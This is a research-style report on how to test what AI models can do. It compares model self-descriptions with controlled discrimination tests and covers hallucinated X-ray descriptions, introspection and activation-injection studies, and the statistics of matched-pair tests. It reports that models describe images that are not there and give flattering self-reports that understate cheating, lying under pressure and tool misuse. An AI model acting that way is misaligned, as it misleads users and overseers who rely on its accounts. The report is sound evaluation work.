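# Discrimination tests and self-description as evidence of what an AI model can do

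## Two kinds of evidence about what a model can do

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a chest X-ray and a question about it, a current model will write a paragraph much like a radiologist's. It may also write such a paragraph when there is no X-ray. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached. On average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt in more than 60% of cases.

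So the paragraph alone can't show that the model can read X-rays, or even that it had one to read. A tester has to change the X-ray and check whether the answers change with it. Evidence about what a model can do includes both the model's statements and how its responses change when a tester varies the relevant factor. Statements are plentiful and easy to get, but controlled tests take work, and people often skip them because the model's own account sounds so complete.

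In this report, a capacity is something a model can do reliably over a stated range of cases, such as telling whether two lines cross. The range is part of the definition because a model may succeed with thick lines that cross at right angles and fail with thin ones that nearly touch. A self-description is anything a model says about its own abilities, perceptions, inner state, confidence or actions. A discrimination test requires the model to respond differently to cases that differ only in the property being tested. A test for fractures would use the same question with two X-rays that are as alike as possible, except that only one has a fracture. A model that answers "fracture" both times gets one right but hasn't shown that it can tell them apart.

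Testers often put the question as a forced choice, which names the options and requires the model to pick one, such as "Is the fracture on the left or on the right?" The advantage is that the chance level, the score expected from guessing alone, is known. It is 50% with two options and 25% with four. The number of questions also matters, because guessing between two options gets six or more out of ten right about 38% of the time, but sixty or more out of a hundred only about 3% of the time.

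A model can also answer open questions correctly by luck, and there the luck is easier to miss. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 522 questions about pictures and video clips. They then ran the same questions without the pictures and clips, and told the model to admit when it had too little information to answer. The score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%, and most of the remaining correct answers were lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. One question was whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. Without the picture, the model correctly answered no, on the grounds that the director was too far away. Anyone grading this answer alone would have seen a correct response with a sensible reason. Repeated attempts showed how much was luck, since without the picture or clip the model answered 67 of the questions correctly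 at least once, but only 4 of them on all three attempts.

### Four kinds of self-description

A model might well write, "I went through all three scans and I'm fairly sure there is a hairline fracture in the second." This sentence reports an action, describes something seen, states a degree of confidence, and assumes that the model can read scans at all. Different facts would show each of these parts to be false, but people tend to believe or disbelieve the sentence as a whole.

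A model's claim that it can read charts covers charts it hasn't seen yet, so its performance on a single chart can't settle whether the claim is true. A fair sample of charts would show the claim to be false if the model did no better with the charts than without them. If the model can read bar charts but not scatter plots, the claim is too broad. Models have so far been poor at describing their general tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.04 between direct self-reports and measured behaviour.

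A model's report of a present perception or inner state ("I see a fracture", "I have picked a number") is harder to check because it can be wrong in two ways. There may be no fracture, or there may be one but the model would have written the same sentence without the scan. In the second case, the model is right about the patient but wrong about having seen the fracture, and a radiologist who checks the scan will find no error. The error can be detected only by removing or swapping the scan and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

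When a model says it has picked a number, there is no scan to check the claim against. A tester can instead copy the conversation at the point where the model has announced its choice and ask each copy to reveal the number. If the copies name different numbers, the model did not have one settled number that it could report at that point.

Researchers can go further when they can inspect a model's internals. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers intervened on the internal computation of eight models and ran matched sham interventions for comparison. None of the models' reports distinguished the two. The researchers also checked two of the models for traces of the intervention in their activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, and found them in both. Such checks usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to see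 whether they carry some information. So in at least those two models, the reports failed even though the intervention had left a detectable trace.

A single wrong answer doesn't show that a model's stated confidence was faulty, since "90% sure" allows for being wrong. Many such statements together can reveal two faults. The numbers may be too high or too low overall, which means the model is poorly calibrated: its stated probabilities don't match how often it turns out to be right. Or the numbers may fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, looked for both. They asked models to estimate, before trying, their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them do the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. But most did better than chance at giving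 higher estimates to the tasks they could solve than to the ones they couldn't, so their estimates were still of some use for sorting tasks.

An estimate of success made before attempting a task is close to a claim of ability, limited to that task, while an estimate made afterwards is about a particular answer. The two can differ. Low confidence also does not show that an ability is missing. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the human participants were unsure about 63 of the 522 questions and got 85.7% of those right.

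The report of an action ("I went through all three scans", "I read all the files") is the easiest to check, and needs no discrimination test. A model that uses tools works inside a harness, the software that passes it prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. If the harness keeps a log, a report of reading a file can be checked against it. The report is false if the log contains no call that opened the file and the file's text didn't reach the model some other way. The log can also show that the text went into the model's input, but not whether the model used it.

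### Why the account can come without the capacity

Fluent description is weaker evidence of a capacity in a language model than in a person, though readers judge both the same way. A person who describes X-rays fluently has nearly always spent years looking at them, so their fluency is decent evidence of the capacity. A language model learned to write from text by people who had the capacity. That text includes radiology reports, captions, descriptions of charts, and phrases like "I can see that". To continue it well, a model needs to capture what sighted people write and in what circumstances. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) draws a parallel with people born blind, who acquire knowledge of how things look through language, and cites evidence that models trained on text learn it the same way. A model can therefore have real knowledge of how things look without being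 able to see.

Even in a careful experiment, it can be hard to tell whether a model's answer comes from how it processes an image or from what people have written about similar images. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), two models from one developer reported many of the classical illusions in the same direction as people do, even after being told the truth. The drawings were new, and the answers flipped when the experimenters reversed the parts that cause the illusion, so memory of famous figures is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models also answered correctly when asked about the physical fact, and they passed a discrimination test in which the drawing contained a real 10% difference. But people also write "this one looks longer" about such figures, and the experiment doesn't settle whether the models had learned to repeat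 it.

The other half of the explanation is the reward. Developers train vision-language models on pictures paired with questions and expected answers. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model can often get to the expected answer from the question and its general knowledge, so training does little to make it use the picture. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not traced the mechanism inside a model. The same pressure exists wherever people or other models grade answers by reading them, because a grader who sees only the answer will reward one that looks right.

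*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also points to a gap in the training data, which contain no missing or mismatched pictures. A model therefore never sees a case where the right response is to say that the picture isn't there. When the researchers added such cases, the rate of answering from blank or wrong pictures fell from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models. The models also began to decline some questions that came with the right picture. The improvement is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove that the gap caused the fault.

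### Human precedents

People's descriptions of their own abilities can also differ from their performance, and neurologists and psychologists had found ways to show this long before language models existed.

In Anton syndrome, a rare result of damage to the visual parts of the brain, patients are blind but deny it. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa et al., 2026) describes a man of 61 who said after surgery that he could see. He didn't blink at a threatening movement towards his eyes, and he wrongly described objects that doctors showed him. Before the operation he had recognised objects only by touch. His pupils still reacted to light, which suggested that the blindness came from his brain rather than his eyes.

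In blindsight, by contrast, some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they are blind in part of their visual field, yet choose correctly between stimuli there when an experimenter makes them choose. Weiskrantz (1996) reports in *Blindsight revisited* that these patients say they are "just guessing", and that only a minority of patients with such damage show blindsight. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* recounts experiments from 1974 with a patient known as DB. When DB moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, his guesses matched the real position only weakly. When he reached for it with a finger, the match was very clear. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance. The difference between DB's eye and finger results suggests that a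 model may fail a test only because the tester asked for the wrong kind of response.

These patients may see a little, dimly, and be cautious about calling it seeing. How much evidence someone needs before answering yes is called their criterion, and a strict criterion would produce denials without any blindness. *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* (1997) reports a test of this with one patient, who detected the same stimulus in yes-or-no trials and in forced-choice trials. The test measured sensitivity, which is how well responses separate two kinds of case, whatever answer the person prefers to give. The patient's sensitivity was higher under forced choice, while that of people with normal vision was not, so caution alone can't account for the gap. But Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022), in *The nature of blindsight*, discuss another patient who was accurate only on trials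 where she reported at least a faint awareness, which looks more like poor vision than unconscious vision.

In healthy people, caution does seem to explain a good deal. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) had volunteers judge which arm of a cross was longer, and on one trial added an unexpected red line. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people were told there had been a line and had to choose left or right, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Further experiments, which included trials with no extra line, showed that people lean towards answering no when asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Each person was shown the line only once, so the 63.6% describes the group, and some people may have seen nothing at all while others saw quite a lot.

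People also misreport the causes of what they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. The passers-by chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when asked. In another experiment, students read a passage from a novel with or without certain descriptions. The descriptions made no difference to the passage's emotional impact, but students who read them said they had added to it. Students who had not read them predicted almost exactly the same effect, so both groups were probably relying on a shared theory of what moves readers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that such reports are accurate when the theory happens to be right. They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they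 expected people to be wrong, that some subjects may have wanted to avoid looking foolish, and that the results don't show that people could never report such causes accurately.

The clinical cases are useful for studying models mainly because they show that report and discrimination are separate measurements, which can disagree in either direction. Their causes don't carry over. Anton syndrome occurs in patients who lost their sight to an injury, whereas a model that describes a missing X-ray has no known injury and may read a real X-ray correctly a minute later. Blindsight, at least as its discoverers understood it, involves missing experience, and none of these tests provides evidence about whether a model has any experience at all. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) is careful in borrowing the term anosodiaphoria, which describes patients who know of their deficit and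 are indifferent to it. It applies the term to models that noted a defect in a document and then approved the document as sound, but states that it claims neither a brain lesion nor any feelings in the model.

People who test models have a large advantage over neurologists, who can't test a patient twice from the same starting state. They can ask a fresh copy of the model the same question with the picture, without it, or with a different one, as often as they like, and if the model is open they can also look inside it. *To See or To Please* (2026) did this with nine models. Linear probes on the activations distinguished blank pictures from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in every model, yet the models made up answers for anywhere from 1.1% to 99.4% of the blank pictures.

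## How much a model's own account of itself is worth

A model's statement that it would stick to a right answer under pressure is a prediction that a tester can score. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar scored such predictions using nine behavioural evaluations, which covered exam knowledge, demographic bias, giving in to pushback, cheating for points, lying under pressure, and how models behave when using tools. They tested twelve model entries. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were three leading models of mid-2026, each counted twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

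### Scoring the account as a prediction

Each evaluation has a set of conditions, and the researchers measure how often the model shows the tested behavior in each. In the pushback evaluation, each condition is an exam subject. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions on the subject, a user insists that a different option is correct, and the rate is the share of right answers that the model then abandons. Separately, the researchers ask the model how often it would give in on that subject.

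The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 if they are unrelated to it. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition also scores 0, because its predictions don't mark any condition as riskier than another. Llama 3.3 70B did this on the pushback evaluation, predicting it would give in 0% of the time on every subject.

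The averages over all models and evaluations were as follows.

| What the prediction came from | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate for itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model's estimate for "capable AI agents in general", from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model's choice of which of two situations would bring out more of the behaviour in itself | +0.22 |
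| The model's estimate for itself, after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model's estimate for "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the items | +0.28 |
| Other models' estimates for themselves, after seeing the items, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

One possible excuse for the +0.04 is that a short description leaves out too much. Showing the model the exact items deals with most of this, and the correlation rises to +0.24. (Some of the excuse survives for the tool-using evaluations, where the model sees only how the episode starts and has to guess the rest.)

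But a score of +0.24 doesn't by itself show self-knowledge, because anyone who read the items might do as well. The generic-subject control tests this by keeping the same items but asking about capable AI agents in general instead of "you". The score was then +0.28, a difference within the margin of error, so the models' answers seem to come from a general idea of how AI assistants behave.

Other models' answers about themselves did even better, at +0.35, though some of that lead probably comes from averaging, which cancels out individual errors. A fairer comparison is to score each model's answers against the behaviour of every model in turn. If the answers were about the model giving them, they should fit that model clearly best. They fit its own behaviour only slightly better (+0.27) than other models' behaviour (+0.25).

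The +0.53 in the last row involves no questions to the model. It is high because models are alike in many ways, such as doing badly in the same exam subjects. A tester who saw only a positive correlation between a model's self-description and its behavior could easily mistake this similarity between models for self-knowledge.

### Whether there was anything to know

A low correlation can also arise because there was little to predict or because the measured rates were noisy. With 20 questions on a subject, a model whose true rate is 30% will often come out at 20% or 40%, so even a perfect predictor would have a correlation below 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the correlation a perfect predictor would reach given that noise, called the noise ceiling, for each model and evaluation. They left out cases where the behaviour was too noisy or too constant to rank the conditions. When the models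 were shown the exact items, their estimates for themselves typically reached only 27% of the ceiling, so noise doesn't explain the low correlations.

The ceiling also helps estimate how much of the behaviour is specific to one model. If *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models, and *c* is the ceiling, the specific share is 1 − (*r*/*c*)². For example, if *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The researchers' estimates ranged from about 0.04 for exam knowledge to about 0.97 for policy breaches by tool-using models. A model's failure to predict its own exam knowledge is therefore very weak evidence that it lacks self-knowledge, because almost none of that behaviour is specific to the model. The failure to predict policy breaches is stronger evidence, although some of that variation may be of a kind that no model could report.

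GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in 24 conditions involving blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die. If it says "I would never do that" about these scenarios, the statement matches everything the researchers measured. The correlation doesn't capture this match because the model's behavior didn't vary across the conditions.

### Flattery, and a better way to ask

Models gave more favourable estimates when the question said "you". On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. When models could see the exact test items, the gap was 9 points. On exam knowledge, where a high score is good, naming the model raised its estimate. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, so it describes the data rather than confirming a prediction. However, they had correctly predicted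 beforehand that self-reports would understate harmful behaviour.

The flattery helps to explain why a forced choice between two situations (+0.22) did better than a directly stated rate (+0.04). A model can say that one situation is riskier than another without putting a number on its own misconduct. In the evaluation of tool misuse under pressure, almost all answers to the direct question were denials and the correlation was zero, while the forced choice reached +0.21. The generic question also did better than the direct one, so the forced-choice answers may still reflect knowledge of AI assistants in general.

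Leading models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of smaller models. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, they scored 0.02 higher, but the margin of error ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest advantage is still possible.

### Comparing models with one another

A model may be right that it is more cautious than most models even if it can't say when it will be cautious. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested claims about how a model compares with others. Earlier researchers had given models personality questionnaires written for people, which may not have suited them. Contreras wrote 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models, 30 times each. The answers grouped into five traits: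 responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same traits. The average correlation between a model's self-report and its human ratings was .09, with a margin of error from −.07 to .18. The ratings were reliable enough that accurate self-reports would have produced correlations of .55 or more. People were most consistent in rating guardedness, where the correlation was −.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it far more guarded than average.

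Verbosity was the partial exception, at .40, though with only 25 models even this could be chance. Self-reported verbosity barely tracked the number of words a model wrote (.12). It more closely tracked people's impression of how much a model added that they hadn't asked for.

The models described themselves very consistently, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. Using another AI to grade their behaviour may not reveal inaccurate self-reports. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated .53 with ratings by AI judges but only .18 with ratings by people. That difference was barely statistically significant in a single test, so the finding needs replicating, but it is a reason to keep some human ratings in any check of this kind.

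### Experiments that found some self-access

Several experiments suggest the opposite. Most of them concern privileged access, meaning that a model can learn something about itself that an outsider with the same evidence could not learn as reliably. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) use a thermometer to explain why this condition is needed. If someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the reading when you wake, you can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else in the room. Under their definition, a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation.

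In one experiment, models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choice is, was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. A model was no better at judging its own temperature than other models were at judging it.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a positive result on a test of this kind. The researchers trained models to predict simple properties of their own answers, such as the second character of a reply or whether a number would be even. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than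 Llama predicted it, so greater ability in one model can't explain the advantage. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions fitted the new behaviour better than the old (35.4% against 21.7%).

This result passes a version of the other-models control, but only for a narrow range of behavior. Before the special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in to pushback (74.5% accuracy against 76.5%). The models also failed to predict properties of longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model internally works out the first word or so of its answer and then determines the property from that. This would explain the failures, and it would mean that a tester could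 learn the same thing by running the prompt.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised a further problem. A model may predict itself best simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. A fair test therefore compares it with a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start. Song and colleagues took 21 open models with no training in self-prediction and compared the probabilities each model assigned to two sentences with its answer when asked which was better English. If the models had privileged access, each model's answers should have matched its own probabilities better than a near-twin's, but they did not. This leaves open whether Binder's trained models would predict themselves better than a near-twin could, because that experiment did not include near-twins.

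Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own measured behaviour. The models' predictions about themselves improved for the kind of question in the training data, but not much for other kinds. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

### Learned behaviours

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in a particular way without training them to describe that behavior. A model trained to write insecure code would then say that its code was insecure. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reran three of these experiments with very light training. Every answer from the model trained to take risks matched its training, as did 85% of answers from the one trained to write insecure code. For a game in which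 the model tries to get the user to say a secret word, 66% of answers matched for one word and 56% for another.

A model would be unlikely to call its own code insecure based on a general picture of AI assistants, so here the training did shape the self-description. The mechanism may be quite simple, since Bozoukov and colleagues could reproduce nearly the whole effect by adding one fixed pattern to the model's activations. The patterns for risk and for insecure code were unrelated, and each did little for the other behaviour. Perhaps the same push towards risk that makes a model pick the gamble also makes it pick the word "risk" when asked which it prefers, without the model examining itself. Asking the tuned model about AI agents in general would be a good check, since such a push might affect that answer too, but Bozoukov and colleagues don't report trying this.

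Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest another explanation, that pretraining text may already link insecure code with people saying they write it. That can't explain every case. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different factors in a decision. The models reported those weights accurately, though no pretraining text could have linked the weights to anything. The reports may still have come from facts stored during training, without the models monitoring their decisions as they made them.

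### Injected concepts

The experiments in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) come closest to a discrimination test of self-description, because the text stays the same and only the model's activations change. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations as it read a request to talk about bread, then subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts", added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

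At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Across 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to notice one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. Injecting concepts during unrelated questions did not make the model say yes more often. An outsider reading the prompt could not have detected the injection, so the reports pass the test of privileged access. Lindsey warns that failure was still the norm and that further details in the reports, such as a thought feeling "overly intense", may be invented.

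In 2026, several groups studied what the models were detecting. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on where the concept was injected, but never named more than 13.9% correctly. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8% were "apple". The model apparently detected that something was abnormal and then guessed the concept.

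They also asked the models whether *another* model had received an injection, a change of subject much like the one in the generic-subject control. At many injection points the models answered yes as often as they did about themselves, which suggests that the injection merely made them more likely to answer yes to questions of this sort. At other points they answered yes clearly more often about themselves, but even there, at one setting, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

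Singh and colleagues tested whether the models could tell an injection from other oddities. They added trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. Even when the models could answer "the text was manipulated", they couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to odd situations would produce the same reports, but not that models lack introspection.

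*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides the best evidence that more than a bias towards yes is involved. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma 3 27B claimed an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. After that training, it detected 10.8% of injections at one strength and raised no false alarms. The researchers traced this to a circuit in which early parts of the network respond to disturbances and switch off later parts that otherwise produce a "no". When they removed the model's learned tendency to refuse, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms rose to 7.3%. A model's denial that anything has happened inside it may therefore be partly a trained habit. But a circuit that responds to many kinds of disturbance could still be the general alarm that Singh and colleagues have in mind.

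Noticing a disturbance may also be easier than it sounds. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. OLMo 3 32B, with no assistant training, got 89.6% right, where guessing would get 11.1%. A linear probe got 99.1%, and still got 37.2% on an untrained network. The disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to detect, so reporting it needn't require a broad view of what the network is doing. Altering the activations at a slightly later layer cut OLMo's score to 37.7%.

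I accept the narrow claim that some models can report some disturbances in their current processing. That doesn't help much in judging a statement like "I don't lie under pressure", which is about a tendency across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a single run of the network may not represent how often a model behaves in a certain way, in which case the model would have nothing to look up.

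### What self-description is good for

Models can usefully repeat facts they have been given about themselves. Binder and colleagues use the example "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", which a model can get right because the fact is in its training data or its prompt. Such a statement is as good as its source, and a tester who has the source can check it there. The same goes for a record of past behaviour. Given their measured rates on other conditions, the models in *Strangers to Themselves* predicted themselves at +0.19, but a separate model given the same record reached +0.28. The useful information was in the record, and the model it described had no special skill in reading it. (A claim to have finished a piece of work is a different matter, which the harness's log can settle.)

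Self-description is also an easy source of hypotheses. If a model's self-description predicts that it would give in to pushback more readily on law than on chemistry, that is a reason to test law first, and a few dozen questions on each subject will show whether the prediction was right. The results above suggest asking for comparisons instead of rates, showing the model the items, and asking about AI agents in general as well as about "you". The answers may even contain a little information specific to the model being asked. After allowing for what other models' behaviour already predicted, estimates made with the items in view still had a correlation of +0.12 with the model's own behaviour, though some of that could come from better reading of the items.

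A model's denial is a poor reason to skip a test. In the evaluation of tool misuse under pressure, the models' direct self-reports underestimated the rate of misuse by an average of 42 percentage points.

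## Building and scoring a discrimination test

Suppose a model says it can tell whether a photograph of a room contains a lamp. Before testing this, the tester should write down the capacity and its range. The range might be table and floor lamps, lit or unlit, in living rooms and bedrooms, that are at least a tenth as tall as the picture. It determines which pictures belong in the test and which claims the result can support. A tester who sets the range after seeing the answers will be tempted to throw out the pictures the model got wrong as unfair.

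### Matched pairs

The basic unit of the test is a matched pair, two items that are alike except for one change that reverses the right answer. To test whether a model can tell if a photograph contains a lamp, the tester photographs a room with a lamp in it, removes the lamp, and takes the same photograph again. Collecting photographs of living rooms with lamps and bathrooms without them would be quicker, but a model could then score well by recognising bathrooms.

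A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. A model that says yes to everything therefore gets 50% of single items and 0% of pairs, and a model that guesses separately on each item gets 25% of pairs. (The 25% assumes that the two guesses are independent. *VLM2-Bench* (2025) also uses pairs in which the second question is the negation of the first. A model that guesses once and then answers consistently gets half of those pairs right, so chance there is 50%.)

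*TwinPast* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 350 pairs of videos to test whether video models take account of what happened earlier in a video. Both videos in a pair end with the same frames and come with the same question and answer options, but the earlier events differ, and so does the right answer. One system, VideoLLM-online, answered 40.9% of individual questions correctly but got both answers right in only 0.9% of pairs. It gave two different answers in 1.7% of pairs, so nearly all of its correct answers came from pairs where it gave the same answer for both videos.

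The pair score is the product of two parts, *D* and *C*. *D* measures how often the model's two answers to a pair are valid and differ from each other. *C* measures how often, when they do differ, the model has got both right. The real-time version of Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash had a *D* of 57.1% and a *C* of 86.0%, for a pair score of 49.1%. The version that received whole videos had a *D* of 89.1% and a *C* of 93.0%. The real-time version was usually right when it gave different answers, and it lost most of its points by giving the same answer twice. Answers that vary at random produce correct pairs and fully reversed pairs equally often, so subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones removes the effect of luck on average.

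The two halves of a pair can still differ in a way the tester didn't intend. Yang and colleagues checked for this by covering parts of the picture. Covering the part that determined the answer cut one model's pair score from 82.9% to 12.0%, while covering an equal area elsewhere never changed a score by more than 3.4 points.

Sometimes it's worth including test items on which the obvious shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models whether two photographs showed the same animal. In the hardest pairs, the different animals looked alike and the photographs of the same animal looked different. On these pairs, 17 of the models did worse than chance. Random guessing would have scored close to chance, so the models must have used something in the photographs, most likely overall resemblance.

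### Options, order and baselines

In a forced choice, the wrong option (the foil) should be chosen as carefully as the picture. People mention lamps in living rooms far more often than anvils, so a model can answer "Is there a lamp or an anvil?" from word associations alone. A vase would be a better foil. Each word should be the right answer equally often, and the options should match in length and style.

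The balance matters for "can't tell" options too. In OVO-Bench, an older video benchmark, "Unable to answer" is the correct answer to all 186 questions meant to catch hallucination. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Flash scored 88.7% on these questions with no video and 52.7% with 64 frames.

The tester then asks every question with the options in both orders, or in all four rotations if there are four options. Otherwise, a model's habit of choosing the first option can be mistaken for the capacity being tested, or can hide it.

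To get the ablated-input baseline, the tester removes the input that is supposed to be necessary and runs the same questions again. This baseline can be well above chance. In the benchmark by Rayeed and colleagues, half the images in the classification tasks showed chordates, so always answering "Chordata" gives the correct phylum 50% of the time. Three of the 18 models scored below 50% on phylum when given the images.

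A baseline can also show that models need the input to do well on a test. In *VIRA-Bench* (2026), which uses videos of online tutoring, two models scored 55.9% and 59.7% with the video and its speech transcript, but only 29–30% with just the questions and options, where guessing would get 25%. In a stricter comparison, the model gets a description of the missing input. For one set of yes/no questions about video, *STRAND* (2026) reports 52.6% from the question alone and 59.8% with a detailed caption added, and suggests comparing scores with both figures instead of with the 50% expected from guessing.

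If the yes/no pairs are perfectly matched, removing the picture leaves two identical prompts, so the expected score is 50% whatever the model does. Running the test without pictures is still useful because it shows which answer the model gives by default.

The items should be new to the model, since published ones may have been in its training data along with their answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether language models can tell human from AI writing, using chat messages that students had written for the study and local newspaper articles that were apparently never available in digital form. The drawback of such material is that other researchers can't rerun the test. Laubrock couldn't share the texts and added a second test on public data, with three sets of 748 pairs of true and false statements.

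### How many trials

Suppose the model gets 15 of 20 two-way choices right. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of right and wrong answers, 21,700 contain 15 or more right ones, so guessing would do this well with a probability of about 0.02. The score is fair evidence that the model isn't guessing, but it gives only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy. A 95% Wilson interval, one of the methods that the software library *evalci* (2026) provides for right/wrong scores, runs from 53% to 89%.

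Twenty trials are also too few to find a weak capacity. A model that is right 60% of the time reaches 15 out of 20 only about 13% of the time. The number of trials needed to tell a true success rate *p* from 50% is roughly

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

where 1.96 comes from using a two-sided 5% test and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a true rate of 60% this gives about 194 trials. For 70% it gives 47, and for 55% it gives 782.

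The number of items a test needs depends heavily on the true rate the tester assumes. *KinyaMed* (2026), which plans a test of how reliably a system catches critical medical cases, calculates that showing a rate above 91% takes 365 items if the true rate is 95% and 1,535 if it is 93%.

The tester should fix the number of trials before starting. When there is no real effect, someone who checks the result at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as it is significant at the 5% level, will still find one about 14% of the time.

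Asking about the same 20 pictures ten times each doesn't give 200 independent trials. If answers about the same picture have a correlation of ρ and there are *m* of them per picture, the equivalent number of independent answers is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ρ at 0.5, the 200 answers are equivalent to about 36 independent ones. Near-duplicate questions cause the same problem but are harder to notice. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 video benchmarks and estimated that a typical draw of 200 questions contained only about 32 distinct ones.

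Repeats are still worth running because they show whether the model answers the same item consistently. Some should vary the wording, and others should negate the question so that the correct answer flips ("Is this room without a lamp?"). If the model scores well with only one phrasing, the range the tester wrote down at the start was too wide.

To compare scores with and without the picture on the same items, the tester can use McNemar's test, which counts only the items where the two results differ. If 12 items are right only with the picture and 3 are right only without it, 15 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 3.5% of the time.

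### Separating sensitivity from a leaning towards yes

Many models favour one answer without always giving it. Signal detection theory separates this bias from the ability to tell two kinds of case apart. If a model is asked whether a picture contains a lamp, a yes is a hit when there is a lamp and a false alarm when there isn't. The hit rate, *H*, is the proportion of pictures with a lamp that get a yes, and the false alarm rate, *F*, is the proportion of pictures without a lamp that get a yes.

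The theory assumes that each picture gives the model some amount of evidence for a lamp, and that the model says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold *k*. For pictures without a lamp, the evidence follows a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For pictures with a lamp, the curve has the same width but a higher average, d'. The sensitivity d' is therefore the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

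Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, and let z turn such a share back into x. The share of no-lamp pictures above the threshold is Φ(−*k*), so z(*F*) = −*k*. The share of lamp pictures above it is Φ(d' − *k*), so z(*H*) = d' − *k*. Subtracting the first from the second gives

d' = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

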